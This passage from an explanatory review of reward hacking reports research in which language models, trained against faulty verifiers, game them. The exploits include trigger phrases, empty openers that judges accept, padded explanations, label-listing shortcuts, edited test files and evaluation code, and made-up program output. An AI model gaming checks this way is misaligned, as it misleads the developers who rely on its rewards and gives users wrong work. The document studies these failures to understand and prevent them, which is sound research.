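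These pushes add up to a gain for the wrong answer if the accepting prompts' share of the total weight is greater than V. The verifier's overall false positive rate isn't part of this calculation. Suppose the model gives a wrong answer equally often on 64 prompts, all the overlaps are the same, and the verifier accepts it on 16. When V is 20%, the accepting prompts push it up by 16 × 0.8 = 12.8 and the others push it down by 48 × 0.2 = 9.6, so it gains. When V has risen to 50%, the pushes are 8 up and 24 down, so it loses. The same error can therefore become more common early in training and less common later.

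To test the idea, Li and colleagues trained a transformer with about 100,000 parameters to multiply two digits between 2 and 9. There are 64 such problems and only 100 possible two-digit answers, so they could compute every probability exactly. The verifier accepted the right answer and one wrong answer on each problem. The accepted wrong answer was different for every problem in one condition and the same for all 64 in another, with further conditions in between. The false positive rate was the same in every condition.

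The initial supervised training included a few examples of the accepted wrong answers. Afterwards, the model gave the right answer with an average probability of 44%, and the hacked share was 0.128. The researchers then ran 400 steps of exact policy gradient with the Adam optimiser, using ten random seeds per condition. When each problem had its own wrong answer, the hacked share fell to 0.025 and accuracy reached 97.4%. When all the problems shared the same wrong answer, the hacked share ended at 0.160 and accuracy at 84.0%.

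The fall to 0.025 is reliable, but the rise to 0.160 is not. The 0.160 figure has a standard error of 0.050. The ten runs ended between 0.02 and 0.56, and their median, 0.11, was below the starting value. In this setting, using the same wrong answer for all problems mainly kept training from removing it.

Li and colleagues averaged the hacked share over problems because the pooled figure can mislead. Suppose the verifier accepts 90% of responses to an easy problem and 10% of responses to a hard one, and that all the accepted responses to the easy problem are right but half of those to the hard problem are wrong. The pooled hacked share is 5%. If training raises acceptance to 100% on both problems without changing the mix on either, the pooled share becomes 25%. In the multiplication task, this effect alone would have added 0.057 to the pooled share. Moya and colleagues use a pooled share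 in their growth conditions, and that share can grow without exploits displacing right answers on any single prompt.

#### Removing the shared parameters

To test whether shared parameters caused the difference, the researchers gave each problem its own copy of the transformer, starting from the same trained weights. Each doubling of the number of problems that accepted the same wrong answer raised the final hacked share by 0.021 with a shared network and by 0.002 with separate copies, where the 95% interval included zero. When all 64 problems accepted the same wrong answer, using separate copies lowered the hacked share by 0.090 and reached 95.9% accuracy.

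A second control changed only the verifier. In the main experiment, supervised training had taught the model each wrong answer mostly on problems where the verifier would later accept it. Here, every condition started from the same model, which gave one wrong answer about equally often on all problems. Training suppressed this answer whenever the verifier rejected it on some problems, even when the verifier accepted it on half the problems. The theory predicts this because, with the answer spread evenly, the problems where it was accepted had only half the weight, while the acceptance rate rose well above half during training.

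The threshold is still only a rough guide. It accounts for the effect identical answers have on each other but omits other effects of sharing, which were about as large. Li and colleagues found that the predicted direction matched the exact effect of the other problems for 93% of the averages over tested problems and 70% of individual problems.

#### Step size

The learning rate made a large difference. The table shows how much the average hacked share changed from its starting value of about 0.13.

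| Update rule | Learning rate | Each problem has its own wrong answer | All problems share one wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact gradient, Adam | 0.0003 | −0.103 | −0.051 |
| Exact gradient, Adam | 0.001 | −0.102 | +0.028 |
| Exact gradient, Adam | 0.003 | −0.098 | +0.600 |
| Exact gradient, Adam | 0.01 | +0.210 | +0.869 |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | 0.0003 | −0.102 | −0.032 |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | 0.001 | −0.098 | +0.623 |
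| GRPO, groups of 8 | 0.003 | −0.077 | +0.869 |
| Plain gradient steps | 0.3 | −0.077 | +0.867 |
| Plain gradient steps | 1 | +0.153 | +0.771 |

In every row, the hacked share ended higher when the problems shared a wrong answer. Whether it ended above its starting value depended on the step size. With Adam, the hacked share barely changed on average at a learning rate of 0.001, but at 0.003 the average rise was large and the share rose in all ten runs. The verifier accepted nearly every response at both rates, so an engineer could not have used reward to identify the safer one.

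Some of this effect doesn't come from sharing parameters across problems. At a learning rate of 0.01, Adam also raised the hacked share by about 0.11 in a control policy with separate parameters for each problem, regardless of how many problems accepted the same wrong answer. Under exact gradient flow with separate logits, an accepted response that starts out less likely than another accepted response can't overtake it. Adam rescales each parameter's step, which can let a wrong answer overtake a right one that started out more likely.

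Li and colleagues also varied the number of accepted wrong answers per problem from one to eight, which raised the false positive rate from 1% to 8%. Differences in how many problems shared an error explained 43% of the variation in the log-ratio of wrong to right accepted answers, and differences in the false positive rate explained 12%. A count of a verifier's mistakes would therefore have been a poor guide to the outcome. (They also compared ways of repairing the verifier, which a later section discusses.)

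The multiplication task is far simpler than language-model training. Its answers were two digits long, the researchers planted the errors instead of letting the policy find them, and a shared error was always the same string. A language model that prints expected outputs writes a different program for every task, so its responses share a habit but not the exact text. Nobody has yet measured whether the same threshold applies to habits. If it does, an exploit that works on any task, such as overwriting the test file, should spread more readily than one that relies on a gap in a single task's tests. Li and colleagues suggest that this could explain why some studies find that training amplifies reward hacking while others, such as Zhang's work on thin test suites, find that it mostly preserves what the starting model already did.

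## What happened when language models were trained against faulty checkers?

The multiplication experiments used a tiny transformer. Egashira and colleagues trained much larger models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, against verifiers with deliberate errors. The task was adding and subtracting three to six decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check these answers exactly, so the researchers could train on a faulty verifier and still measure the true reward of every response. They trained for 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, using 64 new problems per step and four responses per problem. They set the difficulty so that both models started near 20% accuracy and reached about 90% when trained with a correct verifier.

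### Delay, plateau and collapse

The runs with faulty verifiers ended in three ways. Some were delayed, learning more slowly than an error-free run but finishing close to it. Some plateaued, improving at first but stopping well short of the error-free run. Others collapsed, losing true reward, sometimes nearly all of it. The table shows each model's accuracy on 500 new problems after training.

| Verifier error | Outcome | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
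|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | Delay | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formatting mark | Delay | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | Plateau | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | Plateau | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | Collapse | 0.6% | 2.0% |

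Systematic false negatives did little lasting harm because the models learned to avoid whatever triggered them. In the most extreme test, the verifier rejected every right answer written in English, so nearly all right answers failed at first. Qwen switched to Chinese, while OLMo kept writing English but added repetitive words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Once the verifier accepted their right answers, both models learned the arithmetic.

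The verifier that accepted near misses caused a plateau. By about step 50 it accepted nearly every wrong answer the models gave, because the models had learned to produce near misses. Almost all responses then earned the same reward, which left little signal to change the policy further.

Either "Certainly" or "python" earns full reward whatever the answer. The results differed because both models also changed the rest of their response, in a different way for each word. With "Certainly", they opened with the word and then worked through the sum, mostly correctly. With "python", they wrote a short program and made up its output, since they had no way to run it. One such response to the sum above gave −33.054, when the right answer is 79.637.

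The researchers also counted how many problems each model solved at least once in 16 attempts. The untrained Qwen model solved 86.2%. The model trained with "Certainly", which had plateaued, solved 90.0%, so it could still find nearly as many right answers as after error-free training (91.0%), but it gave them less consistently. The model trained with "python", which had collapsed, solved only 4.0%.

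Some of the improvement before a plateau may also be shallow. Just sampling less randomly raises the untrained Qwen model's accuracy from 20.6% to 53.3%, most of the way to the 64.3% it reached with "Certainly".

### Predicting which errors cause a collapse

To explain the difference between the two words, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a trigger t, a piece of text that the verifier always accepts:

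C(t) = average of A*(y) over the responses y that contain t

A* is the advantage a correct verifier would have assigned. C(t) is positive when responses containing the trigger are right more often than the model's other responses, and negative when they are right less often.

They tested this idea on OLMo3-7B with about 60 three-word phrases, training a separate model for each. Every phrase appeared in 5% to 15% of the untrained model's responses. These four runs show the pattern:

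| Phrase the verifier accepts | Share of responses at the start | Conditional advantage | True reward at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |

Training collapsed when the verifier rewarded a common phrase with a negative conditional advantage. The model rewarded for "reason step by" ended up repeating its instructions, which contained those words, without giving an answer. Training plateaued when the rewarded phrase had a positive conditional advantage, whether the phrase was common or rare at the start. When the rewarded phrase was rare and had a negative conditional advantage, it faded, and training went almost as well as with a correct verifier.

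The phrase "let me verify" faded even though the verifier accepted it every time. Right answers also earned full reward and started out about three times as common, so training may have favoured them, as the equations for equally rewarded responses imply. By the same reasoning, "reason step by" should have faded too, because it was slightly rarer than right answers, but it didn't. Repeating the instructions is the same behaviour on every problem, whereas each problem has its own right answer, so shared parameters probably gave the repetition an advantage, as they did for shared wrong answers in the multiplication task.

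The four runs above do not closely fit Gupta and Joshi's summary that the loss in accuracy follows the product of conditional advantage and initial frequency. The product is about −0.017 for "reason step by" and −0.008 for "let me verify", but their final rewards were 0.02 and 0.89. The product for "to the result" is +0.033, yet that run finished with a lower reward than "let me verify". Conditional advantage and initial frequency are more useful as separate warning signs. Neither was tested on phrases with an initial frequency below 5%, so the experiment provides little evidence about exploits that start at 1% or less.

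The exploit also needs a reliable reward. When the verifier accepted "python" only half the time, the models didn't exploit it. When it accepted the word 80% of the time, Qwen began to collapse but started recovering after about step 100. The size of the advantages would explain this. If every response contains "python" and the verifier always accepts it, the average reward is 1, and a right answer has no advantage. If the verifier accepts it 80% of the time, the average is about 0.8, and a right answer still has an advantage of 0.2.

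Some triggers are hard for models to hit. When the verifier accepted wrong answers only if the response had a certain length, its false positive rate mostly stayed below 30% and the errors only slowed training. The worst case was a length of around 300 tokens, which models also reached when trained with an error-free verifier.

#### Why fewer false positives can do more damage

In another experiment, the verifier accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer, either too high or too low. This halved the range of wrongly accepted answers and so lowered the initial false positive rate, but the results were worse, especially for OLMo.

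Egashira and colleagues suggest that a one-sided range of accepted answers pushes the model towards consistent over- or underestimates. When the verifier accepts errors equally in both directions, the right answer is in the middle of the accepted range, so the upward and downward pushes roughly cancel. When it accepts only answers that are too high, the middle of the range is also too high.

The three outcomes recurred with three random seeds, two other update rules and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model trained for 250 steps, but they depended on the starting model. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so the error that had made the other two models collapse had no effect on it. Accepting near misses, which had only caused a plateau before, made this model collapse at most of the tolerances tested. It could already get close to the right answers, so it had little left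 to learn from the faulty verifier.

### Judges that accept an empty answer

Egashira and colleagues chose their triggers, but other researchers have found similar ones by accident. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, describe a training run in which another language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, judged each response against a reference answer. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens because it stopped solving problems and wrote only openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge kept accepting. Gupta and Joshi report that 94.26% of responses were "Thought Process:" by the end of the run.

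Zhao and colleagues then tested ten such responses, including a blank space and a colon, on a range of judges and five sets of questions. On average, Qwen2.5-72B accepted them 66.8% of the time and Llama-3-70B 80.6%, compared with 14.6% for GPT-4o, 12.4% for Claude 4 Sonnet and 6.0% for OpenAI's o1. Rates in some cases were much higher than these averages. For example, Claude 4 Sonnet accepted a blank space on 57.7% of problems from MATH, a set of competition-style mathematics questions. Larger judges weren't necessarily safer. Qwen2.5-7B accepted only 12.6%, far less than the Qwen model ten times its size.

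An ordinary accuracy test wouldn't have caught this. Qwen2.5-72B agreed closely with human graders on normal responses and scored 94.3% on VerifyBench, a public test of verifiers. Those tests use attempts to answer the question, but a policy in training can move to responses that hardly ever appear in them. The judge's accuracy on normal responses then matters very little.

A bare opener is never a right answer and works on almost any question, the same two properties that led to collapse in the arithmetic experiments. It is probably also easy to discover, because language models often begin a solution with these words and only have to stop early.

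Chance still affects whether a policy finds an exploit like this. Gupta and Joshi report that training on MATH with a judge that could only accept or reject collapsed in 5 of 10 random seeds. Within about 170 steps, the collapsed policies had settled on giving mostly empty responses.

#### Rules or a model?

A program that compares answers by fixed rules won't accept a colon as a right answer, but it rejects many answers that are right. Yuzhen Huang and colleagues compared the two approaches in *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025). On mathematics, according to Gupta and Joshi, at least 99% of the answers that rule-based verifiers accepted were right, and the verifiers accepted 86% to 93% of all right answers. On a more varied set of questions, they accepted fewer than 60% of the right answers.

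Model-based verifiers did better on a fixed set of responses, but during training the policy learned to exploit a fine-tuned verifier that wrote out its verdict as text. The proxy reward diverged from the true reward at around step 450. Simple patterns could fool verifiers of this kind in up to 77.9% of cases. Verifiers that output only a score resisted these patterns, and the policy didn't exploit the one used in training.

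The rule-based verifier's mistakes also lower accuracy. Gupta and Joshi cite training runs by Xu and colleagues in which final accuracy was 51.82% with the usual false negatives and 54.46% after the researchers repaired them, a difference of under 3 points. The harm was greater when Zhao and colleagues' judge made the opposite mistake and accepted wrong answers, because the policy stopped answering questions.

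### Verifiers that check only part of the task

A verifier can apply its check perfectly and still reward the wrong behaviour if the check leaves something out. Helff and colleagues studied such a case in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026). The model sees labelled examples, such as trains travelling east or west, and must write a rule that explains them, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". The verifier checks only whether the answer gives each example its correct label, so a model can pass by listing the labels one by one instead of writing a rule.

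Reasoning models trained with verifiable rewards, including GPT-5 and Olmo3, took this shortcut, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral did not. According to Gupta and Joshi, one model listed labels on up to 74% of hard tasks. Comparing the two groups gives only weak evidence about the cause, because they differ in many ways besides the training method. The researchers therefore trained models with each of two verifiers. With the original verifier, the shortcut appeared, and at about step 250 the proxy reward began to separate from the true reward, which stopped improving. The shortcut disappeared with the second verifier, which required an answer to hold up on a logically equivalent version of the problem.

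#### Training against a rubric

Medical advice and scientific explanations rarely have a single right answer, so some developers score them with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that a language model checks one at a time. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used rubrics to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions. In one set of runs, a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, checked the criteria, and in the other, a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, did. The researchers also had three even stronger models from different companies score the same responses against the same rubrics, but never used those scores in training.

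Every 25 steps, the researchers counted the criteria that the training verifier had just begun to mark as satisfied but all three other models rejected. They weighted each criterion by its importance in the rubric.

| Training verifier | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

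The share of mistakes among new credits could have risen even if the policy wasn't getting better at triggering the verifier's errors, because real improvement could have run out while the verifier kept making mistakes at the same rate. But the weak verifier's scores also kept rising after those of the three judges had levelled off, which is harder to explain without exploitation. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the policy trained with the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong verifier was still improving at the end. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same rise in wrongly credited criteria.

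The wrong credits fell into three groups of similar size. In some, the response met only part of a criterion that asked for several things. In others, the verifier gave credit for something the response only implied. In the rest, it accepted a related idea in place of the specific one. The proportions barely changed during training and were nearly the same for both verifiers, although the weak one gave about seven times as many wrong credits. The policy seems to have triggered more of the kinds of mistakes the verifier already made, without finding a new kind.

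A better verifier also can't fix a rubric that omits something important. Even with GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier during training, judges using the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. The trained model's responses were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. The rubrics mostly rewarded a response for mentioning things, so adding material raised its score.

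#### An exact measure of the true reward

Mahmoud and colleagues had to use other language models, which also make mistakes, as a stand-in for the true reward. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, chose a task where they could compute the true reward. Their model explained the decisions of access-control programs, which allow or block an action based on ten features, such as the user's role. These features have only 124,416 combinations of values, so the researchers could work out exactly which features mattered to each decision. The true reward was high when an explanation cited those features and no others.

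They then built seven faulty versions of the verifier and trained a 4-billion-parameter model on each for 150 steps. The model had a true reward of 0.731 at the start. Training on the exact reward raised this to an average of 0.871. These were the results for three of the faulty versions:

| What the verifier rewarded | Proxy reward at the end | True reward at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Citing features that are enough to determine the decision | 0.940 | 0.667 |
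| Citing the relevant features, with no penalty for extra ones | 0.974 | 0.692 |
| Stating the right decision, whatever the explanation | 1.000 | 0.714 |

In the top two rows, the model learned to pad its explanations. If three features determine a decision, those three plus five irrelevant ones also determine it, so citing more features can never lower the proxy reward. The explanations came to cite about eight features when three were enough. They didn't become unusually long, so a length limit wouldn't have revealed the problem.

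The verifier in the last row failed for a different reason. Every response soon stated the right decision and earned full reward, so the model had nothing to learn from in 137 of the 150 steps. The same plateau occurred in the arithmetic experiments, but here it began before the model had learned anything useful.

Random errors in reading the explanations weakened learning. Several other faults did no harm, because the verifier still ranked better explanations above worse ones. One of the harmless versions used a language model as a judge, but only to identify which features an explanation cited. That is a narrower job than deciding whether a whole answer is right, so the result doesn't contradict what Zhao and colleagues found.

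Before training, the researchers also measured how often each verifier preferred the worse of two explanations. This rate, together with whether the verifier tended to score too high or too low, predicted the kind of failure, but they needed a short trial run to see whether the rewards would all become equal. For the same number of wrong preferences, verifiers that scored too high did about 2.3 times as much damage as those that scored too low. In ten repeat runs with other software settings and models, training on the verifier in the top row always gave a worse result than training on the exact reward, and the difference was clear in seven of them. How much worse the result was varied too much to predict.

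### Exploits that start out rare

Padding an explanation takes many small steps that each raise the reward a little, whereas overwriting the test file is a single unusual act that a model might almost never try on its own. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), Khalifa and colleagues built a task for studying this second kind of exploit. The model must combine given numbers to reach a target, but it can also alter the code that evaluates its answer. The proxy reward was the result of that evaluation, and the researchers used the true reward only for measurement.

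According to Gupta and Joshi, 2 of 8 models learned to hack the evaluation through reinforcement learning alone. The true reward of those 2 models stopped rising while the proxy rose. In another set of runs, 6 models first went through supervised fine-tuning on examples that included some hacking. Two of them hacked, and their true reward fell. Hacking peaked at 80% to 90% of responses.

Most of the models therefore did not learn to hack, even after fine-tuning on examples of the exploit. To test whether there had been too few examples, Khalifa and colleagues varied the share of hacking in the fine-tuning data while keeping the amount of data fixed. As the policy-gradient equations predict, a larger share made hacking appear earlier in reinforcement learning in all three small models they tested, and the models trained on the lowest share, 5%, started hacking latest and hacked the least.

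Some models began using the exploit after their legitimate performance had stopped improving, while others stopped producing solutions that had been working. In both cases, the exploit became more common as real performance got worse, the same crowding out seen in the running example.

*Right in the Right Way* (2026) repeated the task with 15,000 training problems and with demonstrations, 10% of which showed hacking. Under ordinary training on the proxy, the model quickly stopped doing the arithmetic and edited the test file instead. A model trained directly on the true reward reached much higher accuracy, so the faulty reward was responsible, not the demonstrations alone.

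An exploit can also fail before it succeeds. Gupta and Joshi summarise an experiment by Wu and Tang (2026) in which the policy could overwrite its evaluator. Its early attempts failed and became rarer, but it later succeeded and the exploit spread. By the end, one model, Phi-4-mini, was hacking in 99.9% of its responses and solved 1.2% of the problems. A developer who saw the early decline might have thought the danger was over.

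MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found that reward hacking learned in production training environments can generalise into broader misalignment. Zhang suggests that this depends on the behaviour being a form of cheating. If so, rewarding a model for an honest but incorrect program that passes weak tests may not have the same effect.

### Wrong programs that didn't spread

Zhang's own experiment is the strongest evidence on the other side. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 250 MBPP tasks and changed only the tests that determined the reward. One set of runs used the original, thin tests, and the other used the additional tests from the extended version. Each set had five random seeds and ran for 400 steps. Zhang preregistered the main predictions and the analysis method.

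The model trained on the thin tests earned 8.37 percentage points more reward during training than the other model, but this inflated reward reflected almost no difference in ability. On 292 new tasks, scored with the more thorough tests, it was 0.20 points behind the other model, with a 90% confidence interval from 0.74 points behind to 0.42 points ahead.

Many incorrect programs passed the thin original tests and were rewarded. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that passed these tests but failed the additional ones. About 48% were wrong, and the rest failed for other reasons, such as mistakes in the additional tests. In 11.9% of the groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program failed the additional tests, so the update reinforced only those programs.

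If training had amplified these errors, they should have made up a growing share of the accepted programs. Their share was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. In later runs of 800 steps with two other small models, it didn't grow either. (The test for one of those models was weak: it would have missed a rise of four points about 63% of the time.)

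Zhang then looked for the same mistakes in the models before training, comparing wrong programs that passed the thin tests. Of 11 recurring wrong outputs, 9 were at least as common in these programs from the untrained models as in those from the trained models, or 7 with a different way of combining the models. The original tests had failed to remove mistakes that were already there. For each task, the share of accepted programs that were wrong before training also predicted the share during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

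These mistakes were ordinary bugs that varied from task to task and had little in common with editing a test file. In the largest group of wrong programs for a single task, all 55 were distinct. According to the theory of shared wrong answers, such errors should be hard to amplify.

Another, less reassuring possibility is that the share stayed flat because training didn't change the models' behaviour much, which gave an exploit little opportunity to spread. Accuracy on new MBPP tasks improved by only 2.3 to 2.9 points, compared with more than 60 points in the arithmetic experiments with a correct verifier. Zhang limits the conclusions to models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and notes that the experiment couldn't reliably detect a loss of less than 1.5 points.

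Wrong answer keys seem to be similarly hard to exploit, because learning one wrong entry doesn't help with the next question. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by Zhu and Kang (2026), who replaced the reference answers with wrong answers produced by a model. When they replaced every reference answer, accuracy on MATH-500 ended 9.0 points lower, although 16.4% of the replacements turned out to be right.

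### Amplified or inherited?

Training can amplify an exploit that was already present in the untrained model. Any exploit that spreads must have appeared at least once beforehand or emerged from similar behaviour. OLMo was already repeating "reason step by" in 12.8% of its responses before the faulty verifier made that habit dominant. Researchers can distinguish amplification from inheritance by measuring how much more common the exploit becomes, and whether it also becomes more common when the reward is correct.

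A high proxy score alone doesn't show that a model has learned to exploit its judge, because selecting among responses the model already produces can also inflate the score. Zhang cites work by Zhou (2026) in which choosing the best of several responses, without any training, reproduced the inflated scores that models had reached by training against a language-model judge.

The arithmetic experiments are the clearest evidence of amplification, because the researchers measured false positives throughout and also ran the same training with a correct verifier. The evidence from the padded explanations is nearly as clear, since the number of cited features rose beyond its initial range only when the verifier failed to penalise extra ones. Helff and colleagues' training runs isolate the verifier as the cause, but their comparison of released models doesn't. Khalifa and colleagues changed how common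 the exploit was at the start and found that its later growth changed too. Zhang's experiment is the clearest case of inheritance, because Zhang took the same kinds of measurement and found almost no growth.

These results are compatible. The exploits that became dominant were habits a model could use on nearly every prompt, such as opening with a rewarded phrase, padding an explanation or editing the test file. The errors that did not spread were specific to individual tasks. But the studies also differ in model size, length of training and how much the policy changed, so the pattern could have other causes. Nobody has yet repeated Zhang's comparison using a larger model, a test suite with both kinds of error, and enough training to change the model's behaviour substantially.

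## What changes when the training data are fixed?

In nearly all the experiments so far, the policy generated its own training data, so the results combine the effect of a faulty reward with the effect of a policy that keeps resampling high-reward outputs. We can separate the two by changing only the source of the data and keeping the reward and the update rule the same.

### One dataset or a new one each round

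A simple update rule makes the comparison easy. The learner weights each response by its proxy reward and refits the policy to match the weighted data. In the running example, 1% of the starting policy's responses are exploits, which count 1.0 each, and the rest are honest responses, which count 0.8. After one refit, the exploit's share is

0.01 × 1.0 / (0.01 × 1.0 + 0.99 × 0.8) = 0.0125

A learner that refits to the same dataset gets the same policy every time. If it instead draws a new dataset from the updated policy each round, the exploit's odds grow by a factor of 1.0/0.8 = 1.25 per round.

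| Round | Exploit's share, one fixed dataset | Exploit's share, fresh samples | Average true reward, fresh samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 0.792 |
| 1 | 1.25% | 1.25% | 0.790 |
| 10 | 1.25% | 8.6% | 0.731 |
| 21 | 1.25% | 52% | 0.382 |
| 42 | 1.25% | 99.2% | 0.007 |

Both learners use the same faulty scores. With fixed data, the factor of 1.25 always applies to the original 1%, whereas with fresh data it applies to a share that earlier rounds have already raised. Training on fresh data is therefore a step-by-step version of the replicator equation.

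A fixed dataset also preserves honest responses. By round 42, fewer than 1% of newly sampled responses are honest, while 99% of the stored responses still are. A designer who notices the reward error can rescore the stored responses and refit.

Fixed data also reduce the risk of new exploits. If the exploit initially made up 0.01% of the model's responses, a dataset of 1,000 responses would miss it about 90% of the time. An on-policy run with 1,000 batches of 64 would sample it about six times even if its probability stayed constant, but each sample would make it more likely.

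Data that match the current policy drive the loop, even if they weren't sampled from that policy. In *On-Policy Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning Without On-Policy Sampling*, Corrado and Hanna (2023) collect data with a second policy that favours actions that have come up too rarely so far. The resulting batches match the current policy's probabilities more closely than ordinary on-policy samples do. This method would presumably amplify an exploit just as well as on-policy sampling does.

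### When a fixed dataset still leads to the exploit

Refitting to weighted data is a mild form of learning. A learner could instead estimate each action's average reward from the dataset and always choose the action with the highest estimate. The estimates would be 1.0 for the exploit and 0.8 for the honest action, so the learner would switch completely to the exploit after a single pass, even if the dataset contained only one example of it.

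A fixed dataset can reproduce the on-policy path through importance weighting. This method multiplies each recorded response's contribution to training by the response's probability under the current policy, divided by its probability under the policy that produced it, so that old data stand in for new data on average. If the learner includes these weights when it refits, then even with no new responses, the exploit's odds grow by a factor of 1.25 each round and its probability passes 50% at round 21.

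Reweighting a fixed dataset to match the current policy makes estimates noisier. Suppose the dataset has 1,000 responses, 10 of them exploits. When the policy's probability of exploiting reaches 50%, each recorded exploit gets a weight of 50 and each other response a weight of about 0.5. By a standard rule of thumb, the estimates are then about as noisy as estimates from 40 responses sampled from the current policy.

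When an episode has several steps, its weight is the product of the weights for each step. If the current policy is 10% more likely than the old one to take each recorded action, an episode of 100 steps gets a weight of about 13,800. Levine and colleagues note that the estimates remain unbiased but often become too noisy to use, so practical methods also keep the policy close to the one that collected the data. This slows the move towards the exploit, but the objective still favours it.

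Without importance weights, old data bias the policy gradient. The baseline, which has no effect on the average on-policy update, then decides where training ends. Suppose the learner applies the REINFORCE update to the fixed responses with a baseline b below 0.8. Every response then has a positive weight, and the policy settles at an exploit share of

0.01(1 − b) / (0.01(1 − b) + 0.99(0.8 − b))

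The exploit's share settles at 1.25% with a baseline of zero, 2.9% with 0.7 and 17.5% with 0.79. The usual baseline, the average reward (0.802 here), gives honest responses a negative weight, and the policy never settles. The difference between the two logits keeps growing at 0.00396 per unit of time, and the exploit's share reaches 50% at about t = 1,160.

On-policy training with the plain gradient starts at the same rate, but the exploit's share reaches 50% at t = 270. The rate rises with that share and peaks at 0.1, about 25 times the starting rate. In this comparison, on-policy sampling accelerates a shift whose direction is determined by the faulty reward.

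### Value estimates that no new data can test

Fixed data cause a different problem for learners with a critic. To do better than the recorded behaviour, a policy must act differently, so the learner has to estimate what untried actions would have led to. Levine and colleagues call questions about such actions counterfactual queries.

If the critic overestimates such an action, the fixed data contain no sample of its return to correct the error, so the error remains however long training lasts.

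The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why this is especially harmful in Q-learning, where the training target for each step includes the highest estimate among the next state's actions, even if that action is missing from the data. If the next state has ten equally good unseen actions, with the coin-flip errors of 0.5 from the earlier example, the highest estimate is too high in all but one case in 1,024. With γ = 0.99, this can make the estimate for a state ten steps earlier 0.45 too high.

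This problem doesn't require a reward error and remains even with perfect labels, as Levine and colleagues show with results on imitation learning. Suppose every recorded state comes with the best action, and the policy picks a different one with probability ε on states like those in the data. Over an episode of H steps, the best possible bound on the number of mistakes grows as εH², because one mistake can lead to unfamiliar states where more mistakes follow. If the learner can also collect states with its own policy and get the right actions for them, the bound grows as εH. For ε = 0.001 and H = 100, these terms are 10 and 0.1.

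### Two learners with the same data

In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) tested whether an on-policy learner's advantage comes from having better data or from having produced the data itself. They paired two Q-learning agents, identical except for their random initial weights, on Atari video games. The active agent played the game, and both agents trained on its experience, with the same batches in the same order.

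The passive agent generally failed to learn from data that were good enough for the active one. Across 57 games, the two agents preferred different actions in an average of more than 75% of the states in the data after 100 million steps. In about 12 of the games, the passive agent greatly overestimated the value of some actions, and the overestimates kept growing.

A second experiment removed the difference in starting weights. The researchers trained one agent, copied it, and froze the original, which continued to generate data. The copy started with a good policy and trained only on data from that same policy, yet its performance soon collapsed in all but the easiest games.

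Ostrovski and colleagues conclude that the passive agent fails mainly because its neural network generalises wrongly to actions the data rarely include, and that bootstrapping amplifies the problem. When the passive agent used the active agent's estimates as its training targets, the overestimation disappeared, but most of the performance gap remained. The passive agent's performance also collapsed when it learned directly from complete returns, without any bootstrapping.

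Several other results support this explanation. The passive agent performed better when the active agent took more random actions, which gave the data better coverage, and worse with additional training on the same data. When the passive agent trained only the last layer of its network and shared the rest with the active agent, it performed about as well as the active agent.

The most effective remedy was to train the passive agent partly on its own play. The gap shrank substantially when 10% to 20% of the training data came from that play, and it vanished at 50%. The same feedback that spreads an exploit therefore also limits a critic's mistakes. Apart from some random exploration, these agents always chose the action with the highest estimated value, so small errors could change their behaviour abruptly. A policy-gradient learner might be less sensitive to such errors.

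### Sound policies from wrong rewards

Many offline algorithms are pessimistic, meaning they assume the worst about anything the data don't cover. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) found in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that this pessimism can also protect a learner from a badly wrong reward. They replaced the recorded rewards in standard datasets of simulated robots with zeros, random numbers, or the negative of the true reward. In many cases the trained policies still did better than the behaviour in the data, and a few did better than policies trained on the true reward.

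One task was to make a one-legged robot hop forward without falling. An episode ends when the robot falls, so in most of these datasets the longer episodes also have higher true returns. Suppose the learner is given a wrong reward of −0.5 for every step, with γ = 0.99 and possible rewards between −1 and 1. Staying upright forever gives a return of −50. If the robot falls after ten steps, those steps contribute about −5. A pessimistic learner then assigns the worst possible return, −100, to whatever comes next, which discounting reduces to about −90, for a total of about −95. It therefore learns to stay upright. A learner that treated a fall as the end of all rewards would compare −50 with −5 and learn to fall.

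Li and colleagues proved that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately maximises the recorded reward among policies that stay within the situations and actions the data cover. If all of those policies are good, the recorded reward hardly matters. Li and colleagues call offline learning "doubly robust" because it can succeed if either the reward is right or the data are biased in a helpful direction.

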